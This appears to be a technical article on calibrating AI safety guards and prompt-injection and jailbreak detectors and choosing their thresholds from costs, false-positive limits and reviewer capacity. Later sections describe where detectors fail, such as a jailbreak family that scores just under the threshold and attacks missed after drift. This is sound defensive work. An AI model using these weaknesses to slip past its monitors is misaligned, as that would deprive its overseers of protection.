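| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.8% | 46.4% | 43.3% | 33.2% |

Qwen2.5-32B and OLMo have almost the same ECE, but reviewing half the items cuts Qwen's error rate by two thirds and OLMo's by less than a quarter. Much of the harmful content OLMo misses is in items it labels safe with high confidence. Among the dedicated guards, WildGuard's confidence was the best at identifying errors, and ShieldGemma's was worse than the average for general-purpose models.

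The models' own ratings also show that better calibration does not guarantee better ranking. For all six models, the 1-to-10 ratings were better calibrated than the token probabilities but worse at picking out errors. An operator with a fixed number of reviewers would therefore do better with the token probabilities.

Na reports a larger gain for a guard that gives a label without reasoning. The guard's ECE was 4.3%, and referring the least confident half of items for review cut its error rate from 17.2% to 5.5%. No large service could review half its traffic, since even 20% of a million requests a day is 200,000. Ordinary traffic also contains far more obviously harmless requests than these test sets do, so operators would have to measure the benefit on their own data.

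Rules with a fixed confidence limit are more sensitive to calibration. Pham and colleagues compared two versions of their guard, both of which referred uncertain items elsewhere. The version trained for calibration kept 73% to 78% of items, depending on the benchmark. The version without that training kept 34% to 42%, although it had a higher F1 on the items it kept.

Reviewing only the items that a classifier is uncertain about can't catch harmful requests that it confidently scores as safe. Sun et al. (2026), in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, describe the usual rule as two-sided, because the system accepts confident negatives as well as confident positives. A harmful request with a score of 0.01 therefore never reaches a reviewer. To find such requests, the operator has to review a random sample of the traffic that the guard passed.

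### Temperature scaling

The most common correction for overconfidence is temperature scaling. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found it the simplest and fastest of the methods it compared, and often the most effective. It divides every logit by the same positive number T, the temperature, before converting the logits to probabilities. For a guard with two labels this gives:

log-odds after scaling = log-odds before scaling / T

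A temperature above 1 moves scores towards 0.5, and one below 1 moves them away from it. The evaluator chooses the temperature that gives the lowest log loss on labelled data.

Scaling with T = 2 takes the square root of the odds. A raw score of 0.9 has odds of 9 to 1, which become 3 to 1, or a score of 0.75. A raw score of 0.5 stays at 0.5, so verdicts at a threshold of 0.5 don't change.

Verdicts at every other threshold can change. To reach 0.9 after scaling, an item needs a raw score of 0.988, or odds of 81 to 1. If an operator introduces temperature scaling and keeps a threshold of 0.9, the guard will therefore flag fewer items and catch less harm. To keep the same verdicts, the operator has to lower the threshold to 0.75.

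Hu fitted a temperature for each general-purpose model on half the items and tested it on the other half. The best temperatures ranged from 2.7 for OLMo to 9.0 for Llama, and ECE fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Llama's fell from 36.8% to 11.8%. At a temperature of 9, a raw score of 0.999 becomes 0.68, which is closer to the accuracy of a model that is wrong almost half the time. But Llama still flags 85% of harmless items at a threshold of 0.5, and reviewers would still receive the same items first because scaling preserves the order of confidence.

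A high temperature also makes rounding a bigger problem. For Llama, a threshold of 0.9 after scaling corresponds to raw odds of about 387 million to 1, so the evaluator should scale the logits or log-odds rather than rounded probabilities.

The method works less well when the temperature comes from different data. Liu and colleagues fitted one temperature per guard on XSTest and applied it to the other benchmarks. For Llama Guard 3, average ECE on prompts stayed at 16.1%. Fitting the temperature on just 100 examples from the training data of the WildGuard benchmark helped more:

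| ECE on WildGuard test prompts | No scaling | Fitted on XSTest | Fitted on WildGuard data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.6% | 26.0% | 19.9% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 26.8% | 26.0% | 19.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 20.5% | 20.4% | 16.4% |

A temperature fitted to the wrong data can make calibration worse. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports that temperature scaling raised one Llama model's ECE from 17.8% to 25.1% on multiple-choice questions from a new domain.

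Temperature scaling also can't correct scores that are consistently too low or too high. Guard X gives every harmful item a score below 0.5, and no temperature can raise those scores above 0.5. Platt scaling, an older method that Silva Filho and colleagues describe, adds a second number that shifts the scores up or down. It can change verdicts at a threshold of 0.5 without changing the ranking.

A shift of this kind is necessary when prevalence changes. Temperatures fitted on a balanced benchmark give scores suited to a prevalence of 50%. If a score of 0.9 is correct there, the odds of harm are 9 to 1. If 0.1% of real requests are harmful and the two classes otherwise match the benchmark, the odds fall to 9 to 999, so an item that scores 0.9 has less than a 1% chance of being harmful. A low ECE on a balanced benchmark therefore doesn't mean that an operator can read the scores as probabilities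 in ordinary traffic.

### Contextual and batch calibration

Temperature scaling needs labelled data, which an operator may not have. Liu and colleagues tested two methods that don't need labels. Both estimate a guard's general bias towards one label and remove it.

Contextual calibration measures a guard's bias toward one label by giving it an input with no content, such as a single space. Llama Guard 3 gives a space a 90.5% probability of "safe" and 9.5% of "unsafe". The method divides each label's probability for a real item by that label's probability for the space, then rescales the results to add up to 1. An item with a raw score of 0.2 gets 0.2/0.095 = 2.11 for "unsafe" and 0.8/0.905 = 0.88 for "safe". Rescaling gives a new score of 0.70, so the guard now flags an item it previously passed.

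With two labels, this correction is equivalent to moving the threshold. A raw score of 0.095 becomes 0.5, so flagging at 0.5 after the correction is the same as flagging at 0.095 before it. Batch calibration works the same way but uses the guard's average score on a batch of unlabelled items instead of its score for a space. Neither method changes how the guard ranks items.

Contextual calibration lowered average ECE on prompts for five of the six guards, and Liu and colleagues recommend it for that task. But the two benchmarks with only harmful prompts distort this comparison too, because lowering the effective threshold can only help on those benchmarks. Without them, contextual calibration clearly helps only Llama Guard and the defensive version of Aegis. It makes little difference to the permissive version of Aegis and makes the other three guards worse.

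Contextual calibration can increase a guard's ECE. When the input is only a space, WildGuard gives "safe" a probability of 99.5%, so contextual calibration lowers its effective threshold to 0.005. Its ECE fell from 6.3% to 0.1% on one benchmark of harmful prompts. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, where most prompts are harmless, it rose from 33.8% to 58.7%, probably because the corrected guard flagged a large share of the harmless prompts with high confidence.

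On responses, contextual calibration raised average ECE for seven of the nine guards, while temperature scaling lowered it for eight. On agent records and custom policies, Pham and colleagues found that contextual calibration lowered ECE more than temperature scaling did. Their guard had an average ECE of 30% without its calibration training. Temperature scaling lowered that to 18%, contextual calibration to 15%, and calibration training to 8%.

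Batch calibration raised average ECE on prompts for all six guards and lowered it on responses for five of nine. The method can fail because a batch's average score depends on how much of the batch is harmful, as well as on the guard's tendency to score too high or too low. If every item in a batch is harmful and the average score is 0.95, a harmful item that scores 0.90 passes after calibration. On ordinary traffic, where harm is rare, the method can instead flag too many requests. If 0.1% of requests are harmful, a perfectly calibrated guard has an average score of 0.001, so batch calibration would make it flag every request with more than a 0.1% chance of harm.

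## Choosing a threshold for a deployment

Guides often tell operators to choose the threshold with the highest F1 on labelled data. Unitary's *How to select thresholds*, written for users of its moderation scores, suggests this to anyone unsure which metric to use. *FlexGuard* (2026), which describes a guard that scores risk from 0 to 100, does it by default when a small labelled set is available. But F1 changes with prevalence, and it contains no information about what an error costs or how many reviewers there are. An operator can do better by starting from a fact about the deployment:

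| Starting point | Threshold | What the operator needs |
|---|---|---|
| How bad a miss is compared with a false alarm | the probability of harm at which flagging becomes cheaper | scores calibrated for the deployment's prevalence |
| The highest acceptable false-positive rate | a high quantile of harmless scores | harmless items from the deployment's own traffic |
| How many items reviewers can read | a high quantile of all scores | unlabelled traffic |

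### Setting the threshold from costs

Let p be the probability that an item is harmful, C_FP the cost of flagging a harmless item and C_FN the cost of passing a harmful one. If correct decisions cost nothing, flagging has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP and passing has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Flagging is at least as cheap when:

(1 − p) × C_FP ≤ p × C_FN

C_FP ≤ p × (C_FP + C_FN)

p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

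If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the operator should flag anything with at least a 1/21 (about 4.8%) chance of being harmful. Only the ratio matters, so both errors can be measured in any common unit. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) generalizes this rule to cases where correct decisions also have costs, and notes that a cost can be wasted time or the severity of an illness.

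Elkan also warns that people easily measure different costs from different baselines. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, seem to make this mistake in their rule for sending a language model's moderation decisions to human reviewers. Their formula adds the full cost of an error when the system misses one and subtracts the same cost when a reviewer catches one, so it counts every caught error twice. They put the cost of a review at about 0.64 of the cost of an error. At that ratio, review is worthwhile when the model has more than a 64% chance of being wrong, but their formula sets the threshold at 32%.

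The cost formula also fails if the scores aren't calibrated. Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, tested a similar shortcut on models that return a probability for a yes-or-no question. To keep the harmful share of passed items below 15%, for example, the shortcut passes only items that score below 0.15, which works if the scores are calibrated. Across 47 combinations of model and dataset, at limits from 5% to 50%, the harmful share exceeded the limit in 42% of the cases where they could measure it. In one case with a 15% limit, 61% of the passed items were harmful. In another, the shortcut was needlessly strict and passed only 69% of harmless prompts, while a threshold chosen on labelled data passed 97% and stayed within the limit.

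(Their limit would be a poor one for most services. If 0.1% of traffic is harmful, a service that passes everything already keeps the harmful share of passed items at 0.1%.)

An operator without calibrated scores can measure the total cost at each threshold on labelled data and choose the threshold where it is lowest. SLDS LMU's lecture slides *Empirical Thresholding* recommend this because the formula's threshold isn't always best in practice. In their credit example, the threshold with the lowest measured cost was far from the one the formula gave.

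0DIN's *Calibrating SusFactor for Your Traffic*, a guide to a commercial detector of prompt attacks, suggests choosing the threshold that minimizes the number of misses times the cost of a miss, plus the number of false positives times the cost of a false positive. It recommends a labelled sample with at least 100 attacks and 100 harmless prompts. The deployer must weight this sample to match the prevalence of attacks in the deployment. If 1% of real traffic is attacks, raw counts from a balanced sample give misses 99 times too much weight relative to false positives.

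Error costs can also affect the choice of guard. Comparing general-purpose models as moderators, Hu found that OLMo-2-7B had the lowest cost when at most 5% of content was harmful, because it seldom flags harmless items. But the comparison omits the option of using no moderator. By Hu's error rates, OLMo costs less than Qwen2.5-32B only if the cost ratio C_FN/C_FP times the odds that an item is harmful is below 0.19. Passing everything costs less than using OLMo whenever that product is below 0.21. So whenever OLMo costs less than Qwen, no moderation costs even less, though raising the models' thresholds could change this.

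### Correcting scores for prevalence

Bayes' rule splits the odds that an item with score s is harmful into two factors:

odds of harm given s = odds of harm overall × P(s | harmful) / P(s | harmless)

Suppose that prevalence differs between the calibration data and the deployment, but harmful items score as they did before, and so do harmless ones. The last ratio then stays the same, and only the overall odds change:

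new odds = old odds × (new prevalence odds / old prevalence odds)

This is why a score of 0.9 calibrated on balanced data means only about a 0.9% chance of harm at a prevalence of 0.1%.

Combining this with the cost formula gives the threshold for scores calibrated on balanced data, where π is the deployment's prevalence:

threshold odds = (C_FP / C_FN) × (1 − π) / π

Suppose a classifier's scores are calibrated on data that is half harmful, 0.1% of deployment traffic is harmful, and a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. The threshold odds are then 999/20, or about 50 to 1, which corresponds to a score of 0.98. The usual default of 0.5 would be right for this traffic only if a miss were 999 times as bad as a false alarm.

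Prevalence has to come from a random sample of traffic. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), annotators judged 2.7% of random posts on the social network Bluesky to be unsafe, compared with 83.7% of posts that Bluesky's moderators had already labelled. If a guard were calibrated on the moderated posts and gave a random post a score of 0.9, correcting for the difference in prevalence would reduce the estimated chance that the post is unsafe to 4.6%.

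That figure would probably be too low, though, because the correction assumes that only prevalence differs. The harmless posts among the moderated posts looked bad enough for someone to act on, so they probably score higher than ordinary harmless posts. An operator should therefore check corrected scores against some labelled items from ordinary traffic.

### Setting the threshold from a false-positive limit

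An operator who can state an acceptable false-positive rate can choose a threshold without calibrated scores or weights for the two kinds of error. For a limit of 1%, the threshold is the score that only 1% of harmless traffic reaches. Changes in the prevalence of harmful traffic don't move it. *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018) gives an example with a 5% limit. When positive items became twice as common as negative ones, the threshold that minimized total errors moved so far that its false-positive rate reached 25.7%, while the threshold based on the limit did not move.

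The operator has only a sample of harmless traffic, so the measured false-alarm rate is uncertain. If a guard flags ten of 1,000 harmless items, the 95% interval for its true rate runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. On a million mostly harmless requests a day, that means between 4,800 and 18,300 false alarms. Smaller samples leave much more uncertainty. API7's *Calibrate Semantic Screening Guardrails*, a vendor's guide, reports thresholds that flag at most 5% of 40 harmless test items. That allows two false alarms, which is compatible with a true rate as high as 17%.

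Choosing the lowest threshold that meets the false-positive limit on the sample also fails about half the time. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, set the threshold this way on 1,000 simulated datasets of 1,000 items each, with a 5% limit. The true false-positive rate was above 5% for about half of the datasets, and five-fold cross-validation didn't help.

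One remedy controls the average rate. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, flag an email as suspicious if:

(1 + number of sampled harmless emails that score at least as high) / (n + 1) ≤ limit

With a sample of 2,000 harmless emails and a 1% limit, the rule flags a new email only if at most 19 emails in the sample score at least as high. The false-positive rate is then at most 1% on average across all the samples the operator might have drawn, but it can be higher for any one sample. In tests with a fine-tuned classifier, the average rate was 0.6% for every sample size, with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points for samples of 100 and 0.2 percentage points for samples of 1,000. Bista and colleagues recommend using at least 1,000 harmless items.

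Claude Sonnet 4 gave only 11 different scores. Compared with a threshold set on 1,705 harmless validation emails, the rule lowered its false-positive rate from 4.0% to 0.8% and its detection rate from 93.8% to 87.5%. Sampling error is too small to explain a 4.0% rate under a 1% limit. The validation threshold probably fell on a score that many emails shared, which flagged all of them. If so, most of the improvement came from handling ties properly. GPT-4o's scores were so coarse that meeting the limit meant a false-positive rate of 0.1% and a detection rate of only 56.4%.

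### The Neyman-Pearson method

Tong and colleagues offer a stronger guarantee, that the false-positive rate for the operator's particular sample is probably within the limit. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) compares the two kinds of guarantee and prefers the stronger one when a single violation is costly and there is enough data, because it requires a stricter threshold. The method takes its name from Neyman-Pearson classification, which limits one type of error and then minimizes the other. It works as follows:

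1. Choose a limit α on the false-positive rate and an acceptable chance δ of exceeding it, such as 1% and 5%.
2. Score n harmless items that were not used to train the guard, and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. For each rank k, calculate the chance that a threshold just above the k-th score breaks the limit.
4. Use the lowest rank for which this chance is at most δ.

To see where the chance in step 3 comes from, let q be the score that exactly a share α of harmless traffic exceeds. A threshold at the k-th score breaks the limit only if that score is below q, so at least k of the n sampled scores must be below q. Each one is below q with probability 1 − α. The chance is therefore at most a binomial sum:

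P(false-positive rate > α) ≤ Σ C(n, j) × (1 − α)^j × α^(n − j), for j from k to n

The strictest choice is the highest harmless score, k = n, where the sum reduces to (1 − α)^n. Setting this to at most δ gives the smallest sample that can work:

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

For 95% assurance that the rate is at most 1%, the operator needs 299 harmless items, and for 0.1%, 2,995. Larger samples allow a lower threshold. The table compares how many of the sampled items may score above the threshold under this method, at 95% assurance, and under the simple rule of meeting the limit on the sample:

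| Limit | Harmless items | Allowed by the simple rule | Allowed by Tong and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 2 | 0 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 10 | 4 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 100 | 83 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 10 | 4 |

An operator who measures the false positive rate on 1,000 benign items has to aim for a measured rate of 0.4% to be reasonably sure that the true rate is below 1%. The stricter threshold this requires means the classifier detects less harmful content. The measured rate can be only slightly below 1% if the operator tests on 10,000 items instead.

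The guarantee assumes that the sampled items are drawn independently from the harmless traffic the guard will receive. A thousand messages from 50 conversations aren't independent, because messages from the same conversation tend to get similar scores. Taking one message per user is safer. Curated harmless prompts also violate the assumption, because they aren't drawn from the deployment's traffic, and a larger sample can't fix that.

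*Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) shows that label errors can also make the original method too conservative, and proposes an adjusted version. For a guard, the likely error is a harmful item in the "harmless" sample. At a prevalence of 0.1%, 10,000 random requests include about ten harmful ones. If they all score near the top, they take up the four places allowed above the threshold, and the threshold is set far too high. Only the highest-scoring items affect the threshold, so the operator can read the top hundred or so and remove the harmful ones.

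The same method can limit missed harm if the operator uses harmful items in place of harmless ones. But the operator needs at least 299 harmful items to be 95% confident of missing at most 1% of harmful requests. If 0.1% of requests are harmful, finding that many means reading about 300,000 random requests. Harmful items from other sources are easier to collect, but they may not resemble the ones in the traffic. For guards that return only verdicts, *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) proposes choosing among system prompts instead of thresholds. The aim is to pass as many harmless queries as possible with a prompt whose rate of missed attacks is certified to be below a limit.

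### Working back from reviewer capacity

If every flag goes to a human reviewer, the number of flags has to match the number reviewers can read. If reviewers can read 400 of 50,000 emails a day, the threshold is the score that 0.8% of recent emails reach. The operator can set it without labeling those emails or knowing the prevalence or the guard's error rates.

Setting the threshold to match review capacity is the easiest method, but it doesn't show whether the result is good enough. Bista and colleagues give the example of a security team that receives 50,000 emails a day, 1% of them phishing. If the team can review only 400 a day, even a perfect classifier could send reviewers only 400 of the 500 phishing emails. An operator should therefore compare capacity with the expected number of harmful items before looking at scores.

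The operator also chooses whether to fix the threshold or the number of daily reviews. With a fixed threshold, more items are flagged when attacks increase, so the review queue grows. Reviewing the 400 highest-scoring items each day keeps the workload steady, but it effectively raises the threshold when attacks increase.

### Separate thresholds for each category

A guard that scores several categories usually needs several thresholds. Unitary tells customers to set them separately because its scores are uncalibrated, so a score of 0.5 might mean 20% confidence in one category and 70% in another. Its default thresholds range from 0.318 for adult-only content to 0.990 for Nazi swastikas.

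Even with calibrated scores, categories of content need different thresholds if misses are worse in some than in others. If a missed request for self-harm methods is 200 times as bad as a false alarm and a missed insult is five times as bad, the thresholds that minimize expected harm are 0.5% for self-harm methods and 17% for insults.

A single category that doesn't suit the deployment can produce most of a classifier's flags. *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 flagged 28% of annotated therapy dialogues, while OpenAI's moderation service and ShieldGemma flagged 2% and 1%. About 90% of Llama Guard's flags were for "specialized advice", which therapists routinely give. The operator of a therapy service could turn off that category and leave the others unchanged, because raising the threshold for every category would catch less real harm.

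False alarms can add up across categories. To guarantee an overall false-alarm rate of at most 1% with 14 categories, an operator could allow each category 1/14 of that 1% and 1/14 of the 5% chance that the guarantee fails. If the threshold in each category is the highest score among the harmless items, this takes 7,886 harmless items.

Treating the categories together takes far fewer items than treating them separately. The operator first sets provisional thresholds from costs, then raises or lowers all of them by the same amount in log-odds until the share of harmless items flagged by any category meets the limit. Each item's largest log-odds margin over the provisional thresholds serves as a single score, so the Neyman-Pearson method applies and 299 items are enough. The provisional thresholds must be set using data other than these items.

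Rare categories may have too few examples to set separate thresholds. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) addresses a similar problem when checking AI agents' tool calls. It gives each type of field its own threshold and risk limit, and pools the types that it can't certify individually.

### Two thresholds with a review band

With two thresholds, a service can block the highest-scoring items automatically, send the middle ones to reviewers and pass the rest. The costs determine both thresholds. Suppose a review costs C_R, including the delay to the user, and reviewers always decide correctly. Passing an item costs p × C_FN on average, reviewing it costs C_R, and blocking it costs (1 − p) × C_FP. Review is the cheapest option when:

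C_R / C_FN < p < 1 − C_R / C_FP

If a wrongful block costs as much as five reviews and a miss as much as 100, reviewers should see everything with a probability of harm between 1% and 80%. If reviews are so expensive that the lower limit is above the upper one, the operator should use a single threshold.

*Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) supports having moderators review the middle of the score range. For a fixed number of reviews, sending moderators the comments the model was least certain about gave better results than sending those with the highest toxicity scores, which the model can usually handle without review. But "least certain" normally means a probability near 0.5, and when a miss is much worse than a false alarm, the review range has to extend well below that.

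Review bands can also be far too wide for the staff available. As an illustration, 0DIN suggests passing prompts that score below 0.5, reviewing those that score above it, and blocking those above some high threshold. At 0.5, its detector catches 88% of attacks and flags 9% of harmless prompts, so if 1% of prompts were attacks, it would flag nearly a tenth of all traffic. Bista and colleagues propose four tiers, in which up to 10% of harmless emails may get an intervention and up to 0.5% may be blocked. For their team with 50,000 emails a day, the 10% limit would allow 4,950 harmless emails a day to be reviewed or blocked.

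Unitary publishes thresholds in pairs, a high-recall one for sending content to review and a high-precision one for automatic decisions. For violence in videos, they are 0.012 and 0.446. But for two kinds of image, the high-recall threshold is the higher one, which leaves no range of scores to send to review. Either the two numbers were swapped or a single threshold meets both targets, and a customer should find out which before using them.

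### A worked choice

A hypothetical service generates images from written requests. It receives 100,000 requests a day and can hold a request for a few minutes while a reviewer reads it. Its reviewers can read 500 requests a day. Its guard's scores are calibrated on balanced data.

The first step is to agree on how to weigh missed harm, refusals of harmless requests and spending on reviewers. The engineers who run the guard shouldn't decide this alone. The head of safety is accountable for harm that gets through, the product team hears from users whose requests are refused, and someone else pays the reviewers. All of them should take part, and a senior manager should approve the result in writing. A useful question to ask them is how many harmless requests they would refuse to stop one harmful one.

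Deployers should also count harm to people outside the company. Bachar and colleagues estimated the cost of an error from the customers a business would lose, which leaves out anyone harmed who was never a customer. Those people are the main victims of a service that could produce sexual images of real people.

Suppose the group decides that a wrongful refusal is as bad as four reviews and a missed harmful request is as bad as 200. Reviewers should see requests whose probability of harm is between 0.5% (1/200) and 75% (1 − 1/4). The guard should block anything above 75%.

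Next, staff label a random sample of 10,000 requests from different users and find 20 harmful ones, a prevalence of 0.2%. The prevalence odds are 1 to 499, so a 0.5% probability of harm corresponds to a score of 0.715 on the guard's balanced scale, and 75% corresponds to 0.9993. The prevalence estimate has a 95% interval from 0.12% to 0.31%, so the lower threshold could be anywhere from 0.62 to 0.81.

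The sample also shows what each threshold would do:

| Threshold | Harmful requests flagged in the sample | Harmless requests flagged in the sample | Expected flags per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.715 | 18 of 20 | 200 of 9,980 | 2,180 |
| 0.95 | 16 of 20 | 40 of 9,980 | 560 |
| 0.9993 | 6 of 20 | 1 of 9,980 | 70 |

Blocking at a threshold of 0.9993 looks acceptable. With one false alarm in 9,980 harmless requests, we can be 95% confident that the false alarm rate is below 0.05%, or fewer than 50 wrongful refusals a day. The detection rates are much less certain. Flagging 16 of 20 harmful requests is compatible with a true detection rate from 56% to 94%, so staff should keep labelling requests until they have more harmful examples.

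If the team reviewed every request scoring between 0.715 and the blocking threshold, it would have about 2,110 reviews a day, more than four times its capacity. Raising the lower threshold to 0.95 would reduce this to about 490, but the service would then miss an estimated 40 harmful requests a day, compared with 20 at 0.715.

By the group's own weighting, 0.95 is too high a threshold. The extra 1,620 or so reviews at the lower threshold would catch 20 more harmful requests, and the group considers missing those as bad as 4,000 reviews. A score of 0.95 corresponds to a 3.7% probability of harm, so a service that stops reviewing there treats a miss as only about 27 times as bad as a review. The engineers can start with 0.95, first recording what the guard would do without blocking anything, as API7 recommends. But the people who judged a miss to be as bad as 200 reviews should decide whether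 to hire more reviewers or accept the lower figure of 27.

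## Checking a fixed threshold when the inputs change

A threshold stays fixed while new users arrive, attackers try new methods, and the company revises its policy. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to set the threshold and the data the classifier receives in use. An operator who can identify the kind of shift knows which error rate to measure again.

### What each kind of change can move

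At a threshold t, the detection rate d depends only on how harmful items score, and the false-positive rate f only on how harmless items score:

d = P(score ≥ t | harmful)

f = P(score ≥ t | harmless)

| What changes | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence alone | same | same | changes |
| Harmless traffic | same | can change | can change |
| Attacks | can change | same | can change |
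| Definition of harm | can change | can change | can change |

The first row follows from the formulas, and *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) derives the same result for the whole ROC curve. A change in prevalence also miscalibrates the scores, but the correction in the previous section can fix this.

A change in the definition of harm is harder to repair than a change in the inputs, because old labels no longer apply. *Available Guardrails* (2026) compares the two kinds of change for classifiers that abstain when they are unsure. When out-of-scope requests rose to 30% of the traffic, precision fell to 75.3%. Reweighting the old data to match the new mix restored it to 93.5%, though the classifier then decided only 45.5% of cases. When the correct labels changed and the inputs did not, reweighting could not help because there was no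 change in the mix to correct for. Fresh labels restored precision to 91.3% after a mild change, though the classifier then made only about half as many decisions. After a change twice as severe, it abstained on every case even with fresh labels.

Prevalence seldom changes alone. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin describe the problem for medical tests in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (2016). A test makes most of its mistakes on people close to the line between healthy and ill, and a population with a different prevalence usually has a different share of such people. Their simulations included two populations in which 20% of people were ill, but the second had fewer borderline cases. Because of this difference, a test with a detection rate of 85% and a false-positive rate of 5% in the first population had rates of 98% and 1% in the second.

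The same could happen to a guard after a news event that prompts many people to ask about a poison. Prevalence may rise a little, but the number of harmless questions that look suspicious also rises, which raises the false-positive rate. An operator who sees prevalence change should measure both rates again before relying on the first row of the table.

### When the policy changes

If a company changes its policy but not its guard or threshold, the guard flags the same items and only the labels change. Suppose a test set has 1,000 benign items and 250 items at each of four levels of severity. The guard flags 5% of the benign items and, from the mildest level to the most severe, 40%, 70%, 90% and 98% of the rest. Under a strict policy that counts all four levels as harmful, the guard's detection rate is 74.5% and its false-positive rate is 5%. Under a loose policy that counts only the two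 most severe levels, the detection rate rises to 94% and the false-positive rate to 21.7%.

An operator can respond by resetting the threshold for the new policy. *FlexGuard* tests this with a benchmark of 2,000 prompts and 2,000 responses, which annotators graded for severity so that each item has a label under a strict, a moderate and a loose policy. Even with a threshold chosen separately for each policy, Qwen3Guard's F1 on prompts fell from 83.0% under the strict policy to 67.1% under the loose one.

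Much of this drop may occur because F1 depends on the share of items that are harmful, though the paper presents it as evidence that guards are brittle. Half the items are harmful under the strict policy and a quarter under the loose one. A guard with a detection rate of 83% and a false-positive rate of 17% under both policies would have an F1 of 83% under the strict policy and 71% under the loose one.

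Some of the reset thresholds were also useless. Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 66.67% under the strict policy, which is exactly what a guard gets by flagging everything when half the items are harmful. WildGuard's results on responses also match flagging everything, under both the strict and the moderate policy. Maximizing F1 had apparently produced thresholds that flag every item, which the false positive and false negative rates would have made obvious.

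### When harmless traffic or attacks change

Shire and Kim fixed each detector's threshold before testing it on new subjects, and two of their results show that the false positive rate and the miss rate can change independently. Their word-frequency detector flagged 25.2% of harmless legal text, while its detection rate stayed the same. Their DistilBERT detector caught nearly all attacks in text about other subjects, but only 43.5% of those in text about code.

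A change of format can matter even more than a change of subject. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested fifteen prompt-injection detectors on text that AI agents receive from tools such as calendars and banking systems. Liu replayed the correct tool calls from the agent benchmarks AgentDojo and τ-bench without inserting any attacks, so every output was known to be harmless.

At its default threshold, version 2 of ProtectAI's detector flagged 3.8% of ordinary text, 30.1% of AgentDojo outputs and 66.9% of τ-bench outputs. Another detector, PIGuard, gave the highest possible score to a message confirming a password change. False alarms also add up over a task. An AgentDojo task has about 3.5 outputs on average, and if a single flag stops a task, ProtectAI's detector would stop 69% of tasks.

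The detectors ranked similarly by false-positive rate on the two agent benchmarks, with a rank correlation of 0.67 (1 means the same order). The rates themselves were less predictable. Prismor's rate rose from 6.5% on AgentDojo to 46.2% on τ-bench, while the rate for the small version of ProtectAI's detector fell from 12.1% to 1.4%. An operator can use one agent's results to shortlist detectors, but has to measure the false-positive rate on the agent that the detector will protect.

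Detection transferred less well between benchmarks. With the threshold reset on each benchmark to flag 1% of harmless items, PIGuard caught 95.1% of attacks on BIPIA, a benchmark of instructions hidden in documents, but 2.1% on AgentDojo. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, so its BIPIA result is weak evidence of how well it detects attacks in other formats.

Attacks also change with time. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on one month of jailbreaks and ordinary chatbot requests from early 2023, then ran it unchanged on the rest of the year. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% in nine months. The researchers sampled many of the jailbreaks by popularity on a website that collected them, so the speed of this rise is only a rough guide to what a real service would see.

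### Thresholds set on curated prompts

Operators often set a threshold on a public set of harmless prompts because such sets are easy to obtain. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects jailbreak detectors that use signals from inside a language model, such as its activations (the numbers it computes while processing a prompt). They tested four such detectors and a simple baseline, perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable a text is), on four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and twelve families of jailbreak.

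MTK, the detector studied most closely, compares a prompt's activations with those of 800 harmless and 800 harmful reference prompts. Its threshold was set to flag 5% of 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. On other Dolly prompts, the rate stayed close to 5%. On ToxicChat, a collection of prompts from real users, MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless prompts, depending on the chat model.

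Sampling error can't explain the gap. A threshold set on only 200 prompts to give a 5% rate could plausibly give up to about 9%, and most combinations of detector and model exceeded that. Thresholds set on equally small samples of ToxicChat also gave lower rates. On WildChat, another collection of real conversations, the rate exceeded 5% in 19 of 20 combinations, and removing prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak made little difference.

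Part of the reason is specific to MTK and one other detector. Their reference data included Dolly prompts, so they scored Dolly prompts as unusually safe, which made the threshold too low. But the perplexity baseline, which uses no reference prompts, also flagged 12% to 17% of ToxicChat. Prompts from real users are apparently more varied than curated ones.

Setting the threshold on real traffic reduces the false alarms. Setting MTK's threshold on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts lowered its false-positive rate on 500 others to between 3.2% and 5.4%. Its average detection rate across the twelve families also fell, from 96.5% to 57.0% on Llama-2 and from 93.3% to 74.2% on Llama-3. Much of the original detection rate had depended on a threshold that also flagged far too many harmless prompts.

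### A family just below the threshold

The averages don't show how widely results differ between families. One family, SAA, adds a specially chosen string of text to a request. On Llama-2, MTK had an AUROC of 0.942 for SAA but caught only 11.4% of these requests at the reset threshold. When the false-positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%, detection rose to 100%.

The AUROC helps explain this jump. An AUROC of 0.942 means that, on average, 5.8% of harmless prompts outscore an SAA prompt. The SAA prompts all contain the same request, so their scores are probably very close. If nearly all of them score just below the top 5.8% of harmless prompts, a threshold that flags 5% of harmless prompts misses most of them and one that flags 8% catches them all. On Llama-3, the AUROC was 0.918, so 8.2% of harmless prompts outscored an SAA prompt on average, and MTK caught 0.2% of the SAA prompts.

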